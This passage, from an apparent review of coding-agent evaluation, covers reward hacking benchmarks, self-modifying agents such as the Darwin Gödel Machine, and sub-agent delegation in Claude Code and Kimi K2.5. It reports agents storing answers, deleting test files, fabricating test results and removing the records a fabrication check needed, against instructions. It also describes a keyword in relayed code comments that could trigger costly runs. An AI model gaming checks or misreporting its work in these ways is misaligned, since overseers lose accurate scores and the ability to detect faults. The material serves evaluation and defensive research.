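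The function with stored answers fails only the held-out test for 2028, and gets 1900 and 2019 right by luck. An honest programmer who forgot about century years would get the same score, so the score alone can't distinguish a shortcut from a mistake. The function with the stored exception goes undetected because no test uses 2400 or a similar year. The copied function also goes undetected, and no number of held-out tests would reveal the copying, because the code is correct and the tests can't show where it came from.

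EvilGenie found most of these outcomes in real runs. Gabor and colleagues gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems in a folder where the agents could read and edit the visible tests. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. They compared three ways of detecting reward hacking: the held-out tests, LLM judges that read the submitted code, and a check for edited or deleted test files. People then reviewed the flagged cases.

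Fourteen submissions from three commercial coding agents passed the visible tests but failed a held-out test. Reviewers classified seven as reward hacking and three as heuristics, meaning partial methods that work on many inputs. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other heuristic solutions, all from Claude Code, passed every test, including the held-out ones. Claude Code also stored answers in some submissions that failed the visible tests, so a filter that checks only passing code would have missed them.

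The file alarm can also flag behaviour that is not reward hacking. Gemini CLI deleted the test script five times, always after its solution had passed, apparently to tidy up. Gabor and colleagues call this misaligned behaviour, but they do not count it as reward hacking because it did not raise the score.

The LLM judges did best. On 145 problems with clear descriptions, GPT-5 as judge wrongly flagged one submission and missed no known case. But the whole comparison included only 12 confirmed cases of reward hacking, and reviewers only spot-checked the submissions that no method had flagged. Short puzzles are also easy to judge. Zhong and colleagues found that LLM judges caught 86 to 89% of cheating on their impossible puzzles but only 42 to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, where agents sometimes gave plausible excuses, such as compatibility with older versions.

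Agents rarely stored answers on those 145 clear problems. Codex did so on 0.7%, Claude Code on 2.1% and Gemini CLI on none. On nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers, Codex stored answers on four, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a defective test leads agents to take shortcuts even when the task is not deliberately impossible.

### When the visible tests cover only the parts

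Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, applied held-out tests to much larger programs. Their 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, which reads a common data format and takes about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The visible tests check each feature separately, while the held-out tests combine features that the description already requires to work together. The researchers measure the gap

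Δ = *s*_visible − *s*_held-out

where each *s* is the share of tests passed. If an agent passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones, Δ is 35 percentage points.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but their scores on held-out tests varied widely. The gap between the two scores grew with program size. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. Size explains only part of the variation (*R*² = 0.21), since programs of similar size differ in how intricate they are and how easily they divide into parts.

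The most extreme case is a larger version of the leap-year function. Codex had to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a machine can run. It produced a 2,900-line table that matched each visible test program to its stored output. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same search, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software around the agent kept whichever candidate scored highest on the visible tests, so the table became the final product.

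Such exploits were rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping results could not use columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues count this failure in their "reward hacking gap", although they say it was not deliberate. The gap is best read as a measure of how much the visible score overstates the program's quality. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes the same difficulty in a testbed that pairs weak graders with a secure one, where an honest but faulty attempt can also pass the weak grader and fail the secure one.

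This helps to explain why weaker models have larger gaps in SpecBench, even though more capable models generally cheat more in ImpossibleBench. A weak model often fails to make features work together, which widens its gap in SpecBench, but it may also lack the skill to pass an impossible test by cheating.

Showing agents more tests helped only sometimes. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler.

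### Shortcuts when an honest route exists

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often agents take a shortcut when they could do the work honestly. It gives agents multi-step jobs such as analysing logs, training a small model or speeding up a program. The harness records every command the agent runs and every file it reads or changes. Fixed rules then flag shortcuts in that record, while a separate grader recomputes the correct result. A run can therefore count as both correct and exploitative, which a held-out test alone could not reveal.

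One task required the agent to search a large log for certain identifiers, which takes about eight tool calls. In one run, o3 found a file of precomputed answers that the task had not mentioned, and copied the answers in two calls. When Thaman removed access to that file, the same agent solved the task by searching the log.

Rates for 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training, had a rate of 0.6%. R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, whereas V3's relied mainly on examples. The gap between them supports the idea that rewarding success can teach shortcuts, but it doesn't isolate the cause because the models' later training differed throughout.

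Models cheated more when Thaman made the standard tasks harder to do honestly, for instance with more data and tighter time limits, and left the shortcuts unchanged. The cheating rate rose from 0% to 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5, from 0% to 1.2% for Opus 4.5, and from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be significant individually, but the rate rose for all 13 models. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with more cheating on the impossible versions of easy tasks. The two results are compatible, because honest work fails on an impossible task however difficult it is, so extra difficulty does not make cheating more advantageous.

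Agents also took shortcuts more often in longer jobs, and the rate rose sharply once a job reached five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent cannot see. Thaman interprets this to mean that agents are more likely to take shortcuts when they can't verify their own work.

Changes to the environment cut the average rate of shortcuts from 6.5% to 0.8%. Thaman protected the files used in grading, limited what agents could read, varied intermediate results and verified each step. Task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The shortcut rates are lower bounds, since the rules detect only the kinds of shortcut they describe.

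Another way to detect shortcuts reliably is to plant one and record whether the agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* introduced this approach, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies it to command-line tasks. Every detection is certain, but an agent that uses a different shortcut counts as honest.

### Searching is normal engineering

A critic could object that the strict harness tests an artificial skill and penalises resourcefulness, because copying a published fix is good engineering in ordinary work.

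Jain partly agrees: some evaluations are meant to measure how well an agent uses the resources around a real project, and those should allow broad access. CAISI answers that SWE-bench simulates work on bugs that nobody has fixed yet. A developer in that position has no future version of the code to copy from, so an agent's success at copying is little evidence of how it would handle a new bug.

Both sides can be right if evaluators report what each score measures. Opus 4.8's score of 87.1% with open access estimates how often it can resolve a bug whose fix may already be online, while its 73.0% with restricted access is a better estimate for bugs without a published fix. The open score is misleading when someone uses it to estimate performance on bugs without a published fix, or to rank models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 was 1.35 points ahead of GPT-5.5 in the standard harness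 and 2.8 points behind it in the strict one. CAISI's *Background* warns that loopholes in effect penalise models that stay closer to the intent of the instructions.

CAISI's definition of cheating, like AISI's, does not depend on the model's intent. If nobody told the agent not to search, looking up the answer is poor evidence that it would ignore a rule. ImpossibleBench provides better evidence because its agents often violated explicit instructions.

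### NIST's advice on loopholes

Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in late 2025, divide the problem into solution contamination, in which the agent finds information that reveals the answer, and grader gaming, in which it satisfies an automatic grader without doing the intended task. Agents rarely succeeded at either in most of CAISI's records, and failed attempts were much more common. They succeeded at one or the other in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and at least 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit a particular software flaw. Some agents on CVE-Bench crashed the target server by overloading it, which the grader accepted.

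CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends reviewing transcripts, closing loopholes while stating clear rules, and agreeing on standard conditions for each benchmark. Its suggestions for task designers are concrete:

- Remove anything from the environment that reveals the solution, such as later project history or leftover configuration files.
- Stop agents from changing the files used in scoring, or restore those files before grading.
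- Add held-out tests that check different values from the visible ones.
- Decide on internet access for each kind of task. CAISI now runs coding evaluations fully offline, but in cybersecurity evaluations it allows package installation and certain approved sites.
- State all the rules that the evaluator will enforce, and no others.
- Check for violations, and mark a run as failed if it broke a rule to succeed.

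CAISI also had to correct its own CVE-Bench prompt, which had forbidden agents to look up any further details of the vulnerability. Human researchers routinely download a program's source code to study it. The new prompt lets agents do the same, but forbids them to look up analyses of the flaw or ready-made attacks. Under the new rules, causing the required effect by other means counts as a failure. Clearer rules also reduced false alarms when language models reviewed the transcripts.

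CAISI's advice on standard conditions came from a similar discovery. It had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and it learned of the difference only by reading their published transcripts. It now asks benchmark developers to specify which tools and access an agent should have, so that published scores come from the same test.

Closing these channels won't help if a model recognises the test and changes its behaviour in subtler ways. Jain calls this a harder, open problem. Opus 4.6 inferred from the style of a question that it was probably taking a test, even though its prompt didn't name the benchmark.

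## Agents that rewrite their own tools and code

The agents in the benchmark studies changed what they submitted for grading. A coding agent can also change its harness, the software it runs on, because the harness is itself a program. An agent that can repair someone else's project can repair its own harness, and the improved version can then make the next repair, a process called self-bootstrapping. In the experiments below, the language model stays fixed and only the software around it changes.

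An agent's harness, the software around its model, can matter a great deal. Barbaste and colleagues describe a system that automatically evolved a harness from little more than a shell and reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The gain came from new tools, long-term memory and the code between the model and its tools. Rewriting the standing instructions alone did not help.

### A better solution or a better agent

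Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of the field, distinguish the program an agent works on from the agent itself. They write the agent at stage *t* as

*A*ₜ = (*S*ₜ, *H*ₜ, *θ*ₜ)

where *S* stands for its memory, skills, tools and context, *H* for its control code and workflow, and *θ* for the model's parameters. Each task produces a piece of software, a transcript and feedback. If the agent afterwards has the same *S*, *H* and *θ*, it has only solved a task. If the experience changed one of them, a different agent will start the next task.

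Suppose an agent fixes a date-handling bug after many clumsy searches through the project. The fix improves the solution to one task, but if the agent also saves a search script and adds it to its own tools, it may handle later tasks differently. The survey sets four conditions for calling this self-evolution: the change must affect an identifiable part of the agent, it must come from the agent's coding experience, later work must use it, and that work must be better than the unchanged agent's. An unused script fails the third condition. A lasting change can also do harm, as with the island agent that kept rereading its mistaken note about jumping.

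### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the 2000s Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Practical systems can't produce such proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, instead tested the rewritten programs on a coding benchmark. They also borrowed from evolution the idea of keeping many variants, which they stored in an archive.

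The first agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools: a shell, and an editor that could only show or overwrite whole files. The researchers kept it simple so that any improvement would be easy to see. Each round of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) then went as follows:

1. The software picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working offspring.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer.
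3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to 200 in total.
5. A child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. The software discards the rest.

The parent's chance of selection is proportional to

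*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

where *α* is the share of tasks it solved and *n* is its number of working children. An agent that solved half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. With four children its weight falls to 0.1. A childless agent that solved only 20% still gets about 0.05, so a weak variant keeps some chance of producing a better one. The eventual winner on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored below their own parents.

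After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0%. The researchers also ran the DGM on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, with agents that used OpenAI's o3-mini. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to compare agents, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The first agent scored about the same on both sets, so part of the gain on the 50 tasks probably came from choosing the agent that happened to suit them.

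Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with parts of the loop removed or altered.

| Version of the loop | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit (no self-modification) | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent (no archive) | 23.0% | 14.0% |

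The archive made a larger difference than self-modification, because without it one bad edit handicapped every later one. Without self-modification, the system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full DGM, so much of the progress came from searching through many edits, regardless of which agent made them. Self-modification does seem to have made the agents better editors, since 51.3% of the full DGM's children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every edit. But spending was not equal across these comparisons. The full run cost about $22,000, while the two runs with a component removed cost about $10,000 each.

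### What the agents invented

The most productive change gave the editor a command that replaces one exact piece of text and fails if the text is missing or appears more than once. Many later agents descended from the version with this change. Others gained the ability to view selected lines, make several attempts at a task, and have a second model choose the best attempt.

The researchers had instructed the agents to improve themselves, so the self-modification was not emergent, but the agents chose which tools to build. Engineers had already built special viewing and editing tools like these for other coding agents. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that SICA, a separate self-improving agent, also invented a better editor, along with tools for locating named parts of a program. A better editor is a sensible first improvement for any agent that starts with a crude one.

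### False test results and a defeated check

When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a test command and a list of passing results without running anything. Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to look for a fix. They scored each new agent on three tasks, with a maximum of 2 points for real tool use and no fabricated results. An automatic check detected fabrication using records that the harness made whenever a tool ran.

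Over 150 rounds, one line of agents reached 1.67 out of 2.0 points by improving the records and filtering out results that had no real tool call behind them. Another agent reached 2.0 after only two changes because it removed the records that the check needed, although its instructions said to leave them alone. The agent still fabricated results, but the check could no longer detect them.

The researchers noticed this when they examined the code behind the score. The edit that had produced this agent, preserved in the archive, disabled the detection instead of stopping the fabrication. The researchers had already hidden the check's code from the agents, which made this kind of gaming less common but did not eliminate it.

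This was reward hacking, and also cheating, because it broke an explicit instruction. The edit became part of the agent, and its children would have inherited it, so it lasts longer than the benchmark cases, where an agent that copies an answer spoils only one score.

### Tools made for one task

An agent can modify itself without an archive or weeks of computing. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed only the messages that Mini-SWE-Agent sends to the model. The opening prompt says that the agent may write its own tools as scripts. After every command, a short message asks the agent to review its work so far and decide whether a new tool would help.

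Some of the resulting tools were general, such as an editor that printed a warning when the text to be replaced was missing. The usual shell command reports success in that case and changes nothing. Other tools suited a single job. While working on a library catalogue, the agent wrote a program that displayed MARC files, which store publication records, in readable form. Those files were hard to examine with standard commands, and the agent could hardly have known at the outset that it would need to read them.

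On the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, tool-making raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 70.6% to 75.4% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 74.2% to 77.4%. Another test, on 50 problems, measured the effect of the two added messages. Sonnet 4.5 solved 62% with neither message, 64% with only the opening explanation, and 76% with both the explanation and the repeated reminder. The agent made almost as many tools without the reminder (2.9 per problem) as with it (3.3). The reminder may therefore have led to better tools, or the pause to review may have helped by itself. Xia and colleagues did not test an agent that paused to review but made no tools, which would have settled the question.

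Weaker models did worse with the same freedom. GPT-5-Nano's score fell from 44% to 14% because the model misunderstood the purpose of the tools and often got stuck in a loop.

Live-SWE-agent discards its tools after each task and begins the next one as the original agent. Zhou and colleagues still count it as self-evolving because it reuses its tools within a task. Discarding tools limits the damage a bad one can do, but it also means the agent has to reinvent useful ones. Xia and colleagues propose saving useful tools for later tasks, which would then need the same tests as other inherited changes.

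### Successors in 2026

The DGM could rewrite its agents but not the step that proposed improvements. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that step editable too, and the system then added lasting memory and performance tracking to its own improvement procedure. Improvement procedures developed on paper review and robotics also helped produce better agents for grading mathematics. The researchers say this does not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

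*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the highest scores on the DGM's two benchmarks. It gives the editing agent more evidence than the DGM, where each edit starts from one failure. It adds comparisons between the same agent's logs on two different tasks, and between logs from two separate family lines on the same task. A defect that appears in both logs is less likely to be an accident, and a relative that solved the task can show what the failing agent lacks.

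The researchers compared the Mendel system with the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), an earlier successor that chooses parents by how well their descendants perform. Both used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with 200 task attempts and 24 edits. On 60 Polyglot tasks, the Mendel system's score rose from 50.8% to 93.2%, and HGM's rose to 77.9%. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the Mendel system's score rose from 68.3% to 78.3%, and HGM's rose to 73.3%. The five-point difference on SWE-bench Verified amounts to three tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that they ran few repetitions.

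These scores should not be compared with the DGM's original 50.0% to measure progress in self-improvement. The summary in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) shows that the published results come from different models and different sets of tasks. A newer model can raise the score without any improvement in the method.

### Testing an inherited change

Zhou and colleagues recommend freezing the old and new versions of the agent and running both under the same conditions, on tasks that were not used to create or select the change. The evaluation report should include what got worse and what the improvement cost. In practice, the model, the number of attempts and the spending limit should match, or the new version may score higher only because it had a stronger model, more attempts or a larger budget.

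In November 2026, Ren, Rong and colleagues ran such a comparison in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, starting DGM, HGM and their own system, ELITE, from the same agent. DGM and HGM used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to select their agents. The table gives averages over three runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro (used for selection by DGM and HGM) | SWE-bench Verified (fresh) | Polyglot (fresh) |
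|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

DGM and HGM gained about 27 and 28 points on the tasks they had used for selection, but almost nothing on fresh tasks. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, they improved on some fresh tasks, though Ren and colleagues ran each system only once with that model.

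ELITE uses no benchmark scores while it evolves. In each round it writes seven modifications of the same parent, reads the resulting code, and combines the parts that work together. Automatic checks confirm only that the new agent runs and its tools function. Without these checks, the final agents scored below the initial one on all three benchmarks. In one test, Ren and colleagues instead kept whichever of the seven versions scored best on SWE-bench Pro. The score on SWE-bench Pro rose to 91.7%, but the score on Polyglot fell to 62.0%. This was a single run, but it is consistent with the suspicion that repeatedly selecting on one benchmark favours changes that suit that benchmark.

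ELITE also made its largest gain on SWE-bench Pro, even though it never used results from that benchmark, so a large gain there doesn't prove overfitting. The DGM and HGM changes barely helped elsewhere, which is stronger evidence against them.

In 2025 Zhang and colleagues had found better transfer. The agent they evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. The results may differ because the 2025 agents ran on older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for SWE-bench and o3-mini for Polyglot, and a better editor may have helped both. Newer models may work well enough with crude tools, which would leave fewer general improvements to find. Some general improvements remain even for a strong current model. When Ren and colleagues ran ELITE on Mini-SWE-Agent with Claude Opus 5.5, the agent's score rose from 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro, from 70% to 78% on Verified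 and from 72% to 78% on Polyglot.

Swapping the model tests whether a change improved the harness or merely compensated for one model's tendencies. The DGM's SWE-bench agent clearly passed this test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of 200 tasks in the original harness and 59.5% in the evolved one. The agent evolved on Polyglot raised the same model's score on that benchmark only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues present both results as generalisation, but the second gain is too small to be strong evidence. The Mendel harness, evolved with Qwen on SWE-bench Verified, raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 45% to 75% on the same 60 tasks. Because those tasks were not new, this result supports only transfer between models.

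Tests in other programming languages reveal changes that depend on one language's conventions. Zhang and colleagues evolved an agent on only the Python exercises in Polyglot. In the other languages, it did about as well as an agent evolved on all the languages, and far better than the initial agent. Liu and colleagues moved their Polyglot agent to SWE-bench Multilingual, which changes the kind of task as well as the languages, and its score rose from 41.7% to 55.0%. HGM's agent reached 43.3%.

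None of these tests would reveal an agent that has become more capable and less safe. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in personal assistants that can edit their own instructions, memory or tools. Each assistant first adapted to ordinary requests. The researchers then froze it and gave the same new tasks to it and to a copy that had never adapted. In one example, an assistant learned from feedback to be more complete, and later disclosed access details that the recipient did not need and that the unadapted copy withheld. Adapted assistants completed more tasks in nearly every setting, but committed safety failures that the unadapted copies did not. The researchers deliberately searched for tasks that produced this contrast, so the results show that such failures occur but don't measure how common they are.

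When a test finds a fault, investigators need a record of how each version descended from earlier ones to locate the source. For each version, the record should include its parent, the exact code change, the reason for it, the model and settings, and the test results. An investigator can then run neighbouring versions on the failing task until the behaviour appears, remove that version's change, and test again. Agents must not be able to edit the record, since the DGM agent achieved its perfect score by removing records it could access.

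The same line of versions shows which descendants inherited the fault and which earlier agent is safe to restore. Restoring that agent undoes the damage only if the faulty versions changed nothing outside their own code. Liu and colleagues ran their agents in isolated containers without network access or permission to write to the host computer's files. They warn that in production systems, unintended changes could spread in ways that are hard to reverse.

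## Agents that start other agents

Many coding agents can hand part of a job to a sub-agent, a second agent that runs its own loop and reports back to the parent that started it. In 2026, several Claude Code users saw a single request start about a hundred sub-agents.

### How delegation works

For the parent, starting a sub-agent is one more tool call. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes the process in Claude Code:

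1. The parent compares the job with short descriptions of the available kinds of sub-agent, picks one and writes a prompt for it.
2. The harness opens a separate context, which is the text a model can take into account at one time. It holds the sub-agent's own standing instructions, basic facts such as the current folder, and the parent's prompt. Some kinds of sub-agent also load the project's instruction files.
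3. The sub-agent works through its own loop. The files it reads and the errors it meets stay in its own context.
4. It returns a summary, and the parent continues from there.

Giving work to a sub-agent keeps the parent's context small. This matters because a model's context is limited, and models often do worse well before they reach the limit. Willison (2026) puts the usual maximum at about a million tokens and notes that benchmarks frequently show better results below 200,000. For example, if the parent needs to know which of 300 files handle dates, a sub-agent can read all of them and return a list of twelve file names.

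Sub-agents can also work at the same time. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes how Jarred Sumner used hundreds of agents to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from one programming language to another. The agents produced about 750,000 lines of code, and two agents reviewed each file. The work took eleven days from the first commit (saved change) to the merge into the project, and 99.8% of the existing tests passed. Nobody ran a single agent on the same job for comparison, and SpecBench gives reason to be cautious about scores on tests the agents could see.

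Separate contexts also keep one agent's early mistake from misleading the others. In *An autopsy of Claude Code's deep research*, Balic describes asking the tool to find a five-kilometre race with "bubble gum" in its title. The race was named after Bubba Gump, a fictional shrimp brand. Four of five parallel searches found the similar-sounding name independently, so the final answer did not depend on one agent's guess.

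Keeping the agents' contexts separate also loses information. If the user mentioned an hour ago that exported dates must keep their old format, a sub-agent knows this only if the parent repeats it. Two sub-agents with incomplete prompts may make different assumptions, and in Claude Code neither has the tool for asking the user a question. The parent sees only what each sub-agent includes in its summary. Claude Code partly addresses these problems with a "fork" that continues from the current conversation, but a fork doesn't start with a clean context.

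Delegation also makes spending harder to predict, since every sub-agent sends its own requests and has to work out what it is working on. Failures add to the cost, because when an agent in a large Claude Code run stalls, the harness restarts it from the same prompt, up to five times. The new attempt has no record of the old one, but the old one's file changes remain.

### Who may delegate, and with what permissions

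Of the 13 open-source agents that Rombaut examined, five can start sub-agents explicitly, each through a different mechanism, and a sixth, Prometheus, delegates implicitly through the structure of its workflow. Codex CLI gives the model tools to start a sub-agent, send it input, wait for it and close it. OpenCode lets the model choose among specialist sub-agents but fixes each one's tools in the harness. In OpenHands, a sub-agent's actions pass through the same event record as its parent's, which makes them easier to inspect later. Gemini CLI gives each sub-agent a deadline and then one last turn to report. Cline has two simple delegation tools.

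Barbaste and colleagues studied a different but overlapping set of eleven harnesses. Delegation ranges from none in Aider and Mini-SWE-Agent to sub-agents that can start their own sub-agents in Claude Code. Together, the two studies identify at least five of the eleven that can delegate: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenCode and OpenHands.

A sub-agent with more access than its parent could provide a way around a restriction. Claude Code's built-in sub-agents inherit the parent conversation's permission rules, so a user's rule against a particular shell command also applies to them. Most also have fewer tools than the parent. In one mode, a classifier reviews each action before allowing or blocking it. The classifier does not treat a sub-agent prompt written by a script as a request from the user, so an orchestrator can't authorize an action by claiming in the prompt that the user approved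 it.

Restricting a sub-agent's tools by role is less effective if the sub-agent keeps a shell. OpenCode's planning specialist, for example, can't use its editing tools on most files, but it can still run shell commands, which can also change files. To know what a sub-agent could have done, a reviewer needs to check the limits on its shell as well as its list of tools.

Recursion needs its own limit, because a sub-agent that can delegate could start an endless chain. Codex CLI disables the delegation tools at a maximum depth. Claude Code sub-agents have been able to start others since June 2026, and Anthropic's *What's new* (2026) gives a limit of five levels for chains running in the background. At the limit, the harness removes the tool that starts agents or, in a fork, makes it return an error. Depth limits do not restrict how many sub-agents each agent can start. If a parent starts ten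 sub-agents and each of those starts ten more, there are 110 sub-agents at only two levels.

### The 70-agent and 199-agent reports

Two reports from 2026 describe single requests that led Claude Code to start about 70 and 199 sub-agents. AI Productivity's *Claude Code Spun Up 70 Agents Autonomously in Ultracode Mode* reports that the first request came from an unnamed user who asked for a "deep search", and that Claude Code arranged the work in four phases without further instructions.

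Runs of this size use dynamic workflows, a feature Anthropic released in late May 2026. A dynamic workflow is a script that starts agents, passes results between them and determines what runs next. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, Claude usually writes the script for the task, and Claude Code executes it. Anthropic designed the feature for dozens to hundreds of agents per run, so 70 and 199 are both within its intended range.

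Claude Code also has a built-in research workflow called deep-research. The users Balic, Ouyang (2026, *Claude Code Dynamic Workflows*) and Evan-dong (*Claude Code Dynamic Workflows*) have each published counts from their own runs of it.

| Account | Plan | Search | Read sources | Check claims | Write report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balic | 1 | 5 | 16 | 75 | 1 | 98 |
| Ouyang | 1 | 5 | 19 | 75 | 1 | 101 |
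| Evan-dong | 1 | 6 | 28 | 75 | 1 | 111 |

The questions had nothing in common. They concerned a method of training models, servers that connect tools to models, and medical imaging. Yet each run used exactly 75 checkers, because the workflow sent 25 claims to three checkers each. The total is

*N* = 2 + *s* + *f* + 3*c*

where *s* is the number of search agents, *f* the number that read sources, and *c* the number of claims checked. Balic had Claude Code reconstruct the script from the program file and found the three checkers written into it, along with five search angles. A hundred agents in such a run mostly reflect a decision made at Anthropic.

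Ouyang made an ordinary request for research, and Claude chose to start deep-research without being asked to. Evan-dong started it himself by typing its command. Anthropic has since changed deep-research so that it runs only when a user invokes it.

The 70-agent run is harder to classify. With five searches, fifteen sources and sixteen claims, deep-research would start exactly 70 agents. But the report describes four phases and deep-research has five, so a script written for that run is more likely. A total of 199 agents is a poor match for deep-research, because with five searches and 25 claims it would need 117 agents to read sources, far more than in any of the three published runs.

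If Claude wrote both scripts, it chose the phases and the number of agents in each, but it did so in a product that encourages this. The user with 70 agents had turned on ultracode, a setting that makes Claude plan a workflow for every substantial task. Anthropic gives Claude a reference on writing these scripts, and Anthropic's *A harness for every task* lists common patterns that Claude may combine. With ultracode on, Claude Code also omits its warning about large workflows, and in automatic permission mode it does not ask for approval before the first one, so the result could easily seem spontaneous to a user.

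The most reasonable reading is that delegation was a product feature, while the particular division of work came from the model. On that reading the behaviour was self-directed, but nothing in the reports supports calling it emergent, since Anthropic built the mechanism, documented the scale and gave the model instructions for using it. Claude Code saves the script of every workflow to a file, so anyone with access to such a run can compare that file with the built-in script to see which parts Claude wrote.

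Later changes to Claude Code also show how much the number of agents depends on settings. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.202 Major Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic added a target size for workflows in July 2026. Claude had no guideline before then. The default target is now fewer than ten agents, or fewer than five on the cheapest paid plan, but a prompt that calls for more overrides it. The firm limits are 1,000 agents per run and, by default, 16 at a time.

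At first, the word "workflow" in a prompt started a workflow. In early June, Anthropic replaced this keyword with the rarer "ultracode". For some time afterwards, the keyword also worked in code comments from other people that Claude Code relayed into the conversation, so a stranger could have started a large run at the user's expense. The keyword now works only in a prompt that the user typed.

### Kimi K2.5, a model trained to delegate

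In January 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model it had trained to divide up work itself, with no predefined sub-agents or workflow. In the announcement that Willison quotes, the company claims the model can use up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls on one task, and finish up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent.

Moonshot calls the method parallel-agent reinforcement learning in its technical report. During training, an orchestrator receives a task and may create sub-agents, writing the instructions for each. Only the orchestrator learns, while the sub-agents run on a fixed earlier version of the model. The orchestrator treats their answers like any other tool output. If the sub-agents learned at the same time, the training signal would not distinguish a better plan from a better sub-agent as the source of a good result.

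The reward has three parts:

*r* = *λ*₁ *r*_parallel + *λ*₂ *r*_finish + *r*_perf

The last term, *r*_perf, rewards a good final answer. The other two exist because an orchestrator trained only on *r*_perf can learn undesirable behaviors.

One such habit is never delegating. Early in training, dividing the work badly gives worse results than using a single agent, so the orchestrator learns to do everything itself and never gets enough practice at delegating to improve. Moonshot calls this serial collapse. The term *r*_parallel counters it by rewarding the orchestrator for starting sub-agents.

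That reward can lead to the opposite failure, in which the orchestrator starts many sub-agents for no purpose. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism. It is reward hacking, since the number of agents goes up without helping the task. The term *r*_finish rewards subtasks that the sub-agents complete, but this is only a partial defence, because the orchestrator could still hand out trivial subtasks. Moonshot therefore reduces *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ to zero during training, so that by the end only the quality of the answer counts.

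Moonshot also limits the orchestrator by "critical steps" instead of total steps. At each stage, these are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes two steps and three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 20, the total is 44 steps, but the critical count is 22. Splitting the longest job lowers the count, but adding an idle agent does not. The measure tracks elapsed time but hardly limits total computation. A hundred sub-agents taking 20 steps each would also count as 22.

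On BrowseComp, Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6% as a single agent and 78.4% with its swarm of sub-agents. Moonshot also reports that a single agent scored 74.9% when it could clear old material from its context, so most of the improvement did not require delegation. The remaining 3.5 points may partly reflect extra computation. On WideSearch, a test of collecting many facts from the web, the swarm raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0%, and its largest time savings also came on this test.

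Willison tested the model's planning ability by asking it to split the work of building a software plug-in into ten tasks for parallel agents. The model produced ten realistic tasks and worked out which depended on others. The test used one prompt, and no agents carried out the plan.

Kimi K2.5 delegates because it was trained to, even when it chooses which particular sub-agents to create. Such training may also have side effects. The case of OpenAI's message board, discussed later, raises the possibility that it contributes to collusion.

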